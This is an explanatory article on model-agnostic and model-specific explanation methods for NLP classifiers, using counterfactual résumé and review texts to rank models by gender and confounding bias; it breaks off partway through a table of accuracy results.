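# Model-agnostic and model-specific explanations of NLP models for debugging, model selection and confounding audits

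## What is the difference between a model-agnostic and a model-specific explanation?

Natural language processing (NLP) builds models that take in text and return a label, a score or more text. These models once worked mostly with features that people could read, such as word counts. Neural networks replaced these features with long vectors of numbers, and the largest networks have billions of parameters. Nobody can tell by looking at the parameters why one text scored higher than another. Explanation methods try to find out why, from outside or inside the network. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, define explaining as extracting insights into some mechanism of the system and communicating them to the people concerned in terms they understand.

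A developer choosing among several résumé classifiers, each of which returns the probability that an applicant is qualified, may want to know which one's predictions depend most on gender. Accuracy on held-out data is not enough to tell, because a classifier can be accurate while relying on irrelevant features. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. Part of that accuracy came from the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

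A model-agnostic explanation uses only the inputs and outputs of the model being explained. A model-specific explanation uses that model's internals (its weights, gradients or activations) or comes from a method trained for that model alone. Calderon and Reichart point out that a developer with many candidate models can apply the same model-agnostic method to all of them at once and rank them by their vulnerability to biases such as gender bias. However, a model-agnostic method cannot explain what happens inside a model.

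### Three degrees of dependence on the explained model

The two-way split leaves out a difference that matters for ranking. At one end, the developer fixes a test set before seeing any model. It might hold 500 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's gender and whatever follows from it. Every classifier scores both résumés in every pair, and the differences between the scores are the result. The second résumé in each pair is a counterfactual text, meaning a version of the first in which one concept changes and everything that does not depend on that concept stays the same. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for model-agnostic explanation on the fact that such texts do not depend on the explained model.

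Methods one step closer to the model only query it, without using its internals, but they fit something anew to each model. LIME and SHAP are the two best known. Their scores apply only to the classifier and résumé they were computed for.

The most model-specific methods read a model's weights, gradients, activations or attention, or train a lasting explainer for one model. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model as the explainer, which learns to mimic a single black-box model on both original and counterfactual texts. Gat and colleagues consider it a major disadvantage to have to train a separate explainer for every explained model. The distinction from LIME is not sharp, since both methods learn from the explained model's outputs. But LIME's fit serves one prediction and anyone can rerun it, whereas a proxy is a whole model that the developer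 must train again for each new candidate.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes words and measures how the classifier's score changes. It first represents the résumé as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. It then makes many variants by switching random subsets of the words to zero, turns each variant back into text and has the classifier score it. LIME weights each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original (cosine distance for text) and σ sets how fast the weight falls off, so variants closer to the original count for more. It then fits a linear model that minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between its scores and the classifier's, using at most K words to keep the explanation short enough to read. The coefficients are the attributions, or scores for how much each word contributed to the output. The fit is good only near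 this résumé, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even in that neighbourhood.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the rise in profit when that employee joins, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaces employees with features and profit with the model's output. In an invented example, a classifier gives a résumé 0.50 with neither "captain" nor "netball" in it, 0.60 with only "captain", 0.46 with only "netball", and 0.52 with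 both. "Captain" raises the score by 0.10 if it is added first and 0.06 if second, so its value is 0.08. "Netball" lowers the score by 0.04 if it is added first and 0.08 if second, so its value is −0.06. The two values sum to 0.02, the difference between the score with neither word and the score with both. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

A text of M words has 2^M subsets, which is too many to score for a document of 300 words. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, except that its weights follow from the Shapley rule while LIME's are heuristic. Lundberg and Lee also offer faster versions for particular types of model. Linear SHAP uses the coefficients of a linear model, and Deep SHAP passes values back through the layers of a network, so SHAP includes both model-agnostic and model-specific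 methods.

An explanation can also depend on the value chosen to replace a missing feature. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, using zero as the replacement for every feature. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0, as though it had no influence, but if men are coded as 1, it receives −10 under an equivalent model. A developer comparing two classifiers with different codings could mistake the difference in coding for a bias.

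Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, recommend model-agnostic methods for comparing models but warn that the explanations vary with the sample of inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces several sources of uncertainty in LIME. A small gap between two classifiers' scores for the word "she" may therefore come from which variants of the text were sampled. A fixed set of résumé pairs is also only a sample of possible résumés, but every classifier is tested on the same sample.

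### Words and concepts, one text and many

LIME and SHAP, as people usually apply them to text, score words. The developer is asking about a concept, a property that a text conveys, and no single word corresponds to gender. A résumé can convey it through a first name, a pronoun, a women's college or a netball team. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2020) makes the same point with news articles, where a classifier can probably still tell which politician an article is about after someone deletes the name. Adding up the attributions of all the gendered words would not solve this, because someone must first decide which words those are, and because deleting them leaves gaps in the résumé instead of producing the man's résumé the developer wanted.

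Word scores are even harder to use on long texts. The synthetic CV statements in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), generated for testing explanation methods, average 313 words, and few readers will draw a conclusion from 313 scores. A concept-level explanation gives one score each for gender, education and work experience. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) does this for restaurant reviews, with food, service, ambiance and noise as the concepts. An editor takes a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and rewrites it so that the waiter is friendly. The resulting change in the predicted star rating is the effect of service.

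That change is a local explanation, since it concerns one text. An applicant who wants to know why a classifier turned down a particular résumé needs a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over the whole range of texts, and this is what the developer needs. For concepts the two have exact definitions. The individual effect is f(x′) − f(x), where f is the explained model, x the original résumé and x′ its counterfactual. The causal concept effect is the average change:

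E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here C is the concept, c and c′ are two of its values, E is the average over texts, and "do" means that someone sets the concept by intervention rather than selecting texts that already have it. A classifier that scores women lower for engineering posts and higher for nursing posts might have an average effect near zero, so a developer should also look at the spread of individual effects. Generalizing from individual predictions to the whole model is riskier with word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues note that words that matter for one prediction may not matter for the model in general, and vice versa.

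### Where different authors draw the line

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific as the most common way to divide explanation methods, but surveys disagree about which methods belong on which side. CausaLM is the clearest example. To measure a concept's effect on a classifier, Feder, Oved and colleagues train another copy of the classifier's language model until its representations no longer carry the concept, then compare the predictions. Abraham and colleagues call every method they tested model-agnostic, including CausaLM, because all of them "separate the explanation from the model". Yet their own comparison shows that TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP need the explained model's weights, and that CausaLM needs its training regime. Calderon and Reichart classify CausaLM as model-specific.

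Calderon and Reichart also differ from most other authors on LIME and SHAP. Carrillo and colleagues list both as model-agnostic, and Ribeiro and colleagues included the term in LIME's full name. Calderon and Reichart discuss both among the model-specific attributions, because they define a method as model-specific if it needs access to the explained model while the method itself is being trained. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, consider only whether an explanation uses the model's internal structure, and prefer the term "model-aware" when it does. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) uses three classes instead of two, adding a middle one for methods that work on any differentiable model, which includes neural networks generally.

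These papers disagree about definitions rather than facts. Abraham and colleagues ask whether the explainer is separate from the model, Saha and colleagues ask whether it looks inside the model, and Calderon and Reichart ask whether building it requires the model. For someone comparing several candidate models, the last question is the useful one because the answer shows how much work each new model will require. Under the inputs-and-outputs definition, LIME and Kernel SHAP remain model-agnostic, and CausaLM does not.

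Calderon and Reichart sort the whole field into seven families:

| Family | What it yields | Scope | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | a score for each word, rarely for each concept | local | agnostic or specific |
| Probing and clustering | what the model's representations encode | global | specific |
| Mechanistic interpretability | what neurons, layers and other components do | global | specific |
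| Diagnostic sets | performance on texts that target one behaviour | global | agnostic, with rare exceptions |
| Counterfactuals | the change in output when a text or concept changes | local or global | agnostic or specific |
| Natural language explanations | the model's own written justification | local | specific |
| Self-explaining models | predictions from a structure people can follow | local or global | specific |

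Two families of explanation, attributions and counterfactuals, include both model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Attribution methods are agnostic if they only perturb the input and specific if they use gradients or attention. Counterfactual methods are agnostic if they write a new text or find a similar existing one, and specific if they edit the model's representations.

Calderon and Reichart also had a language model label about 2,000 papers from the past decade by title and abstract. Of the NLP papers, 84.6% used model-specific methods and 15.4% used model-agnostic ones. When the labelling model could not determine what access a LIME or SHAP paper required, they counted the paper as model-specific. Such papers make up only 4.3% of the NLP sample, so counting them all as model-agnostic would raise the model-agnostic share to about a fifth.

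### Confounders, mediators and the adjustment set

Causal inference distinguishes different meanings of "swayed by gender." In the CV dataset of Toker and colleagues, gender influences the hiring label only through other concepts, called mediators, such as education and work experience. If a rewrite changes the applicant's gender and lets the work history change as it would have if the applicant had been that gender, the difference in score is the total effect. If the rewrite holds the work history and all other mediators fixed, the difference is the direct effect. A developer who suspects a classifier of reacting to female names needs the direct effect, while one who wants to know how much gender changes scores by any route needs the total effect.

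A confounder is a factor that influences both the concept under study and something else that affects the outcome, so that the two appear linked. Suppose the résumés come from two recruitment agencies. The first handles mostly men and has a designer polish every résumé; the second handles mostly women and sends plain text. The agency doesn't affect anyone's gender, but it determines whose résumés enter the pile, which links gender to layout. The adjustment set is the set of concepts that the developer must hold fixed to separate the effect of gender from the effects of confounders, and here it contains the agency. The developer leaves mediators out of the set to measure the total effect and includes them to measure the direct effect. Gat and colleagues also warn against holding fixed anything that the concept and the outcome both influence, such as whether the applicant got an interview,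 because this too produces wrong counterfactuals.

Confounding can enter at two points, which need very different remedies. The first is training. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that learns to detect a medical condition from the records of several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting markers, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training data. Similarly, if the first agency's clients hired more of its applicants, a résumé classifier may learn that male-sounding text predicts success. This is confounding bias, a model's reliance on a concept that was correlated with the label in its training data only because of a confounder or how the data were collected. The classifier does respond to gender, and the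 developer can address this by retraining it or choosing another.

The data a developer uses to examine a model can also be confounded, which misleads the developer whether or not the model is biased. Suppose a classifier ignores gender and gives 0.8 to polished résumés, which come from one agency, and 0.4 to plain ones, which come from another. The developer collects 100 men's résumés, 75 of them from the first agency, and 100 women's, 25 of them from the first agency. The men average 0.7 and the women 0.5, but the gap within each agency is zero, so the difference comes from the mix of agencies and not from gender. Feder, Oved and colleagues describe the same problem in news articles, where a controversial politician's name is correlated with the writer's choice of adjectives. An explainer that relies only on correlations may therefore report political bias in a classifier that responds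 only to the adjectives.

The error can also hide a real bias if the women's résumés happen to be the polished ones. Testing every candidate classifier on the same résumés doesn't remove the error. A second classifier that doesn't use layout would show no gap on those 200 résumés and would look fairer than the first, although neither responds to gender.

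## Why can one set of counterfactual texts rank several models by confounding bias?

Comparing a classifier's scores on men's and women's résumés misleads a developer because the two groups differ in more than gender. With counterfactual texts, the developer compares each woman's résumé with a version in which the applicant is a man, and does the reverse for the men. Researchers who study people cannot do this. Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of testing whether a female icon reduces the "likes" a post gets on an online forum. The post appeared under one icon, so nobody can observe how it would have done under the other. But a classifier can score the same applicant both as a woman and as a man, so the developer needs only the second text.

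### The effects and how to estimate them

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) introduced the causal concept effect, the average change in a model's output when someone intervenes to change a concept. The paper used it to measure how much a concept in a picture changes an image classifier's output. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect. CaCE_f(c → c′) denotes the effect on model f of changing the concept from c to c′.

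For a single text x, Abraham and colleagues define the individual effect as an average too:

ICaCE_f(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x)

The average is there because one woman's résumé has many possible counterparts. The man might be called James or Robert, and might have played rugby or cricket. The developer never has all of them and works with one or a few approximations. For one text the estimate is f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is an approximate counterfactual, or the mean of that difference over several of them. For the average effect of being a man, the developer takes n résumés and computes

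(1/n) Σ [f(mᵢ) − f(wᵢ)]

where mᵢ is the man's version of résumé i and wᵢ the woman's. One of the two is the original.

The model appears in these formulas only as the function that turns texts into scores, so the texts can be written without using it. This is Gat and colleagues' whole argument that a developer can rank several models on the same pairs. With 500 pairs and 14 candidate models, the developer needs 500 rewrites and 14,000 scores. A fifteenth model requires another 1,000 scores but no new texts.

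The effects are also measured in the units of the models' output. If every model returns the probability that an applicant is qualified, an effect of 0.10 means ten percentage points for all of them. Sometimes the developer has to put the outputs on a common scale. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) compared four models that screen CVs. Two return probabilities over fixed answers, and the other two are large language models that write their answers out. All four assessed the CVs on the same seven criteria, and one formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

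Even on a shared scale, comparing effect sizes can mislead if one model's scores span a narrower range. Suppose a classifier gives every résumé half the score that another classifier gives. All its effects are half as large, including the effect of gender, yet it ranks the applicants in the same order and shortlists the same people. Ranks or decisions are therefore better to compare for shortlisting, and Ul Haq and colleagues also recorded how many places a CV moved and what share of the original top five dropped out. Yes-or-no decisions have a related problem when models accept very different shares of applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen language models with callback rates from 13% to 91%. A model near either end of that range gives most applicants the same answer, which limits how often it can treat two applicants differently.

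### Why attention, gradients and LIME give no such scale

Most current text models are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute attention weights that set how much each token draws on the others. Each set of weights sums to one, so each weight is a share of the total. "Netball" may be one token for one model and three for another, so the two models divide their weights among different tokens. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models through their attributions, spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the characters of each word. All models then have scores for the same words, but the sizes of those scores are still not comparable across models. An attention weight of 0.1 on "she" does not measure how far the applicant's score would move if the applicant were a man.

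A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to a small change in the input. Developers often take it from the logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities with the softmax function. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows why the size of such a gradient can be arbitrary. Add the same function g(x) to the logit of every class, and the probabilities do not change:

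exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, two classifiers that agree on every résumé can have completely different logit gradients. Gradients of the probabilities avoid this problem, but they depend on each model's own word vectors. In a simple network, multiplying all the word vectors by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would shrink the gradients to a tenth without changing any prediction.

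LIME comes closer, because its coefficients are in the units of the output, but they also depend on the fit. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a closed-form formula for the coefficients, which includes the number of distinct words in the document and the bandwidth (the σ in LIME's weights). A developer can hold these factors constant by using the same résumé, bandwidth and random deletions for every model.

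*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes LIME as choosing at random how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them. The average variant therefore loses about half its distinct words, and two models may differ mainly in how they handle the missing words. LIME also cannot change gender while holding experience fixed. "Captain of the netball team" conveys both, so a developer who adds up the scores of the gendered words will count some leadership experience as gender.

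### A ranking that reverses

Two hypothetical classifiers score résumés. Model A adds 0.6 for relevant experience and nothing for the applicant's gender. Model B adds 0.2 for relevant experience and 0.1 if the applicant is a man. In the developer's dataset, 80% of men's résumés and 30% of women's show relevant experience.

Under A, the men average 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the women average 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Under B, the men average 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.26 and the women average 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

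| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average minus women's average | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change when only gender changes | 0 | 0.10 |

Model A ignores gender, but it looks worse by the raw gap because the two groups differ in experience. The pairs rank the models correctly because the man's and woman's versions in each pair have the same experience.

This answer assumes that experience should be held fixed. It should if the difference arose from how the résumés were collected, for instance because one agency handles senior posts and mostly men. If gender shaped the applicants' experience, say through career breaks, then experience is a mediator, and a rewrite for the total effect has to let it change. If gender accounted for the whole difference, the total effects would be 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, and the order would flip back. Both rankings are correct, one for the direct effect and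 the other for the total effect, so the developer has to choose which effect to measure before anyone writes a text.

In this example, the developer could skip the rewriting and compare men and women who have the same experience. Within each level of experience, the gap is 0 for A and 0.10 for B. Feder, Keith and colleagues explain that such a comparison generally requires a measurement of every confounder. It also requires both genders to occur at every combination of the confounders' values, a condition called positivity. They consider positivity unlikely to hold when the confounder is text, because a text has so many features and some phrases almost reveal the writer's gender. For example, a set of résumés may include one from the captain of the women's netball team but none from a man who is otherwise like her. A rewrite can supply the missing résumé, but someone still has to name the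 confounders that the rewrite must leave unchanged.

### What the order-faithfulness theorem proves

Gat and colleagues support their case with a theorem. They call an explanation method S order-faithful for a model f if, for any two concept changes,

E[S(f, c₁ → c₁′)] > E[S(f, c₂ → c₂′)] exactly when CaCE_f(c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE_f(c₂ → c₂′)

An explanation method is order-faithful if its scores rank effects in the correct order, even if the scores are not equal or proportional to the effects. The developer would correctly learn from such a method whether a hiring model responds more to gender or to experience. Toker and colleagues have since turned this property into a test score. For each class, they check whether the explanation ranks two changes to the same text in the same order as the reference effects, so they can grade methods whose scores are on arbitrary scales.

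The theorem has two parts. According to the first, explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof is short because the definition of an approximate counterfactual does most of the work. It requires that

f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where x′ is the true counterfactual. Averaged over many texts, ε vanishes, so the expected estimate equals the causal concept effect, and equal quantities have the same order.

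The other part concerns methods, such as the raw gap between men and women, that use only collected texts, their concept labels and the model's outputs on them. Gat and colleagues show that, for any process that generates texts, a small change to the process, together with a suitable model, makes such a method rank two concepts wrongly. Their construction adds a hidden confounder. Suppose that gaining a degree raises a classifier's score by 0.30 and gaining a second language raises it by 0.10. Suppose also that one agency sends all the applicants without degrees and no others, and prints a footer on every résumé it sends. A new classifier adds 0.40 for the lack of a degree and subtracts 0.40 for the footer. In the collected résumés the two always occur together and cancel, so both classifiers give every résumé the same score, and any such method must explain them in the same way. But if someone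 gives an applicant a degree and leaves the footer in place, the new classifier's score gains 0.30 for the degree and loses the 0.40 for lacking one. The effect of a degree is now −0.10, which ranks it below a second language instead of above it.

(In the formula printed in their appendix, the two added terms have the opposite signs. As printed, the effect of a degree would grow to 0.70. Exchanging the signs repairs the proof.)

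The second part of the theorem rules out explanations based on collected data alone. It doesn't establish how well methods that perturb the text can do. LIME, for example, scores altered texts as well as collected ones. If it deleted the footer from one of that agency's résumés, the score would rise by 0.40 and expose the new classifier.

### From ranking concepts to ranking models

Order-faithfulness is defined for a single model f, so the theorem covers only the ranking of concepts within one model. The developer wants to rank several models on one concept, and order-faithfulness alone does not guarantee that this ranking is correct. For example, a method that estimated every effect at twice its true size for one classifier and at its true size for another would be order-faithful for both, but could still rank the two classifiers in the wrong order.

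The proof of the first part yields a stronger result, which is enough to rank the models. If ε averages zero for a model, the expected estimate for that model equals its true effect, so the expected estimates for A and B come in the same order as their true effects. But ε is an error in a particular model's output, so the condition must hold for A and B separately, and the same rewrites can satisfy it for one model but not the other.

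Write Δ for a model's true effect and b for the average error that the rewrites cause in its output. The measured effect is Δ + b, and the measured lead of B over A is

(Δ_B + b_B) − (Δ_A + b_A) = (Δ_B − Δ_A) − (b_A − b_B)

An error that shifts both models' measured bias equally does not change their ranking. If B is truly the more biased model, the measured order is right as long as the difference in error, b_A − b_B, is smaller than the difference in true bias, Δ_B − Δ_A.

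Suppose, in the example, that whoever rewrites a woman's résumé as a man's also makes the man sound more experienced in a share q of the texts. A's measured effect is then 0.6q and B's is 0.10 + 0.2q.

| Share of rewrites that add experience | Measured effect, A | Measured effect, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

If the slip occurs in more than 25% of the women's résumés, A wrongly looks more biased than B. Only 70% of those résumés lack experience, so the slip would have to occur in more than a third of the résumés where it is possible. The ranking stays correct up to such a high rate because B's true effect is large in this example. If B's true effect of being a man were only 0.02, the ranking would be wrong once the slip rate passed 5%.

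The error is also predictably largest for the model that relies most on the unintentionally changed concept. For example, rewrites from women to men that accidentally change qualifications would count against the classifier that relies most on qualifications.

In Ul Haq and colleagues' results, two models reacted differently to the same edit. The researchers added a single line to the top of each CV, such as "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female", and changed nothing else. Two of the models, Laya and JEV, return probabilities. With Laya, the line moved CVs down by an average of 1.26 places if it read "Male" and 1.15 if it read "Female". With JEV, the average shifts were 0.05 down for "Male" and 0.13 up for "Female". Laya was evidently reacting to the presence of an extra line. A developer who compared the edited CVs with the originals would have mistaken this reaction for an effect of gender,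 and only for Laya. Comparing the two edited versions with each other removes most of Laya's reaction to the extra line.

When a language model writes the counterfactuals, there is no general reason to expect the errors to average to zero. Toker and colleagues argue that these rewrites follow editing habits instead of the process that produced the original text.

### Comparing two models on the same texts

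Even with perfect rewrites, another 500 pairs would give slightly different averages. Using the same pairs for every model also helps with this variation, because the developer can subtract A's effect from B's for each pair and work with the 500 differences.

Suppose B's average effect is 0.07 and A's is 0.05, and that for both models the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for each average is then about ±0.018, and the two intervals overlap. If the models tend to react to the same résumés, with a correlation of 0.8 between their individual effects, the standard deviation of the differences is

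√(0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 0.13

and the interval for the difference of 0.02 is about ±0.011, which excludes zero. Had the developer tested each model on its own 500 pairs, the interval would have been ±0.025, too wide to tell the models apart. The gain disappears if the two models react to unrelated features of the résumés.

The bootstrap gives such an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The developer draws 500 pairs at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, recomputes the average difference, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Related texts have to be drawn as a group. Gao and colleagues made four résumé pairs for each job posting, and they resampled whole postings because answers to the same posting resemble each other. Similarly, a developer with ten rewrites of each résumé should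 resample résumés rather than rewrites, because ten rewrites of one résumé carry less information than ten résumés.

Testing the difference between two models' effects is a better way to compare their bias than testing each effect against zero. In Ul Haq and colleagues' study, a line reading "Female" instead of "Male" raised JEV's score by 0.12 points out of 100, a statistically significant effect. The same change raised the score of GPT-6 Luna, one of the two language models, by 0.33 points, but this effect was not significant. This is because Luna's scores vary more. When the researchers ran unchanged CVs seven times, Luna's scores had a standard deviation of 4.11 points and JEV's 0.50. A reader who went by significance would call JEV the biased one, although its estimated effect is about a third of Luna's. The researchers warn that Luna's result does not imply an absence of bias.

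Comparing more models raises the chance of a false alarm. Fourteen models can be paired in 91 ways, and a developer who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect four or five apparent differences even if all the models are equally biased. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested each of their fourteen models against zero, so they lowered the threshold to about 0.36%.

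None of this protects against bad rewrites. If 40% of them add experience, more pairs will only narrow the interval around A's measured lead of 0.06, and A will still be ranked incorrectly.

### Why signed effects can cancel

When a model favours men in some texts and women in others, the effects cancel in the average. In Gao and colleagues' data on gender, this cancellation is large in some cases and small in others. Each model gave yes-or-no answers on 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed in name and gender.

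| | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the man only | 1,873 | 499 |
| Yes to the woman only | 1,886 | 586 |
| Gap, in percentage points | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Pairs with different answers | 7.8% | 2.3% |

Gemini is less biased than Gemma by the average gap, but it treated the two applicants differently more than three times as often. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no answers, does not detect this because it measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement. If b and c are the counts of each kind, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 0.04 for Gemini and 6.8 for Gemma.

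Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute values of the individual effects, so that a rise in one text cannot offset a fall in another. But this also adds up noise, which signed averages cancel. The two applicants in a pair had different names, for example, so Gemini may have reacted to particular names more than to gender. This noise can be large. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a line stating the applicant's gender, 37% of the CVs in GPT-6 Luna's original top fives fell out, whether the line read "Male" or "Female". Rerunning the unchanged CVs displaced 29.6% of the shortlist, so ranking models by absolute effects would largely rank them by how unstable their outputs are.

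A developer who uses an unsigned measure therefore needs a baseline for each model, such as the change in its scores when the text stays the same, or when one man's name replaces another's. The developer can also average within subgroups, using what Feder, Keith and colleagues define as a conditional average effect, which is the average over a group chosen in advance. For the classifier that marks women down for engineering posts and up for nursing posts, separate averages will show both effects with their signs, while random noise still cancels within each. However, opposite effects can still cancel if the developer did not think to separate the groups in which they occur.

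## How are counterfactual texts produced, and how accurate are the effects they give?

A developer who needs 500 pairs of résumés usually has only one résumé from each pair. In 2023, Gat and colleagues tested two ways to supply the missing one. A language model can write it, or the developer can search a collection for an existing text close to it, which is called matching. Both methods start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second.

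### Writing the missing text

The earlier restaurant review reads, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In Gat and colleagues' graph for restaurant reviews, an unobserved variable, roughly how the diner's evening went, influences the food, service, ambiance and noise. These four concepts then influence both the review's text and the diner's rating.

The back-door criterion gives the adjustment set from the graph. The set must contain nothing that service influences, and it must block every path between service and the outcome that starts with an arrow into service. Here those paths run from service back to the evening as a whole, then through food, ambiance or noise to the outcome. For example, both service and food may suffer on a night when the restaurant is short of staff. Holding food, ambiance and noise fixed blocks all these paths. The set must exclude the diner's rating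 because service and food both influence it. Among three-star reviews, those with bad service tend to have good food, so holding the rating fixed would create an artificial link between service and food.

The language model is then prompted to change service from negative to positive and keep food, ambiance and noise the same. A good answer is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."

Mediators make the instructions harder to follow. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a patient's message about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, a strong cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator, while the loss of taste is a confounder. For the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep both other symptoms fixed. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added that a cough could affect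 the throat. One of the two resulting total-effect rewrites eased the sore throat, but the other largely ignored the cough's possible effect on it.

Either rewrite could be right for one patient. The average over many rewrites is right only if the throat improves in the same proportion of rewrites as it would in real patients. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may get this proportion wrong. They suggest correcting it by reweighting the rewrites, but this requires knowing the proportion in real patients.

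The counterfactual texts were generated in three ways. ChatGPT was prompted either with instructions alone or with three worked examples as well, and T5, a much smaller model, was trained on pairs of original reviews and human rewrites.

### Finding a similar text instead

For matching, the developer needs a pool of texts that already have the new value of the concept, in this case reviews that praise the service. An encoder network turns the original review and each candidate into a vector. The best match is the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original's.

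An ordinary encoder may consider two reviews similar because both mention lobster, even if one diner loved the decor and the other hated it. Gat and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to put four kinds of text in a particular order of similarity to the original:

| Order | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual: a language model changed only the service | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
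| 2 | Valid match: another review with the same values for the other concepts | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
| 3 | Misspecified counterfactual: a language model changed the wrong concept | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| 4 | Invalid match: another review with different values for the other concepts | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

The training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the encoder puts preferred texts closer to the original than other texts. For an original x, a preferred set P and a less preferred set N, the loss is

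L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) / (Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity between x and each text, and τ, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose the encoder gives the friendly-waiter review a similarity of 0.6 and the review without the decor 0.8. The loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.13. The full objective adds six such terms, which together push the encoder towards the order in the table.

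ChatGPT wrote up to ten counterfactuals for each training review. Small classifiers that recognise the concepts then discarded any rewrite in which another concept had changed. After training, matching no longer needs a language model to generate text. The encoder ranks the candidates, and the model being explained scores the top K. The estimated effect is the average of those scores minus the score of the original.

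The details of the training hardly mattered when the pool held only ordinary reviews. Gat and colleagues left each of the four sets out of training in turn, and one measure of error stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. It was 0.66 even when they trained the encoder without any text from a language model. The details mattered only when the pool also contained faulty rewrites. The error was then 0.70 for the full method and 0.83 for an encoder trained without misspecified counterfactuals. A developer whose pool holds only résumés that applicants wrote could probably use the simpler training.

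### Accuracy on restaurant reviews

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, so Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB in 2022. They paid people to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable towards a stated goal, such as making the review negative about the service while leaving everything else the same. The originals and edits together total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every concept as positive, negative or unknown (not mentioned), and five people gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal.

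Each of the four concepts has three values and can therefore change in six ways, which makes 24 interventions in total. The reference effect of an intervention on a model is the difference between the model's outputs on the original text and on the human rewrite. This can differ from the effect on human readers. Changing service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the ratings given by a classifier built on the language model BERT by 1.42.

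An explanation method is accurate if its estimate is close to the reference effect. Both give the change in the probability of each of the five star ratings. Cosine distance compares their directions, norm difference compares their sizes, and L2 (straight-line) distance reflects both. Suppose the human rewrite moves 0.30 of probability from one star to five stars. An estimate of half that change has a cosine distance of 0, and its norm difference and L2 distance are both 0.21. An estimate of the right size in the opposite direction has a norm difference of 0, an L2 distance of 0.85 and a cosine distance of 2. The errors reported below are averages of the three measures, so they are useful for comparing methods but are not percentage points.

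| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
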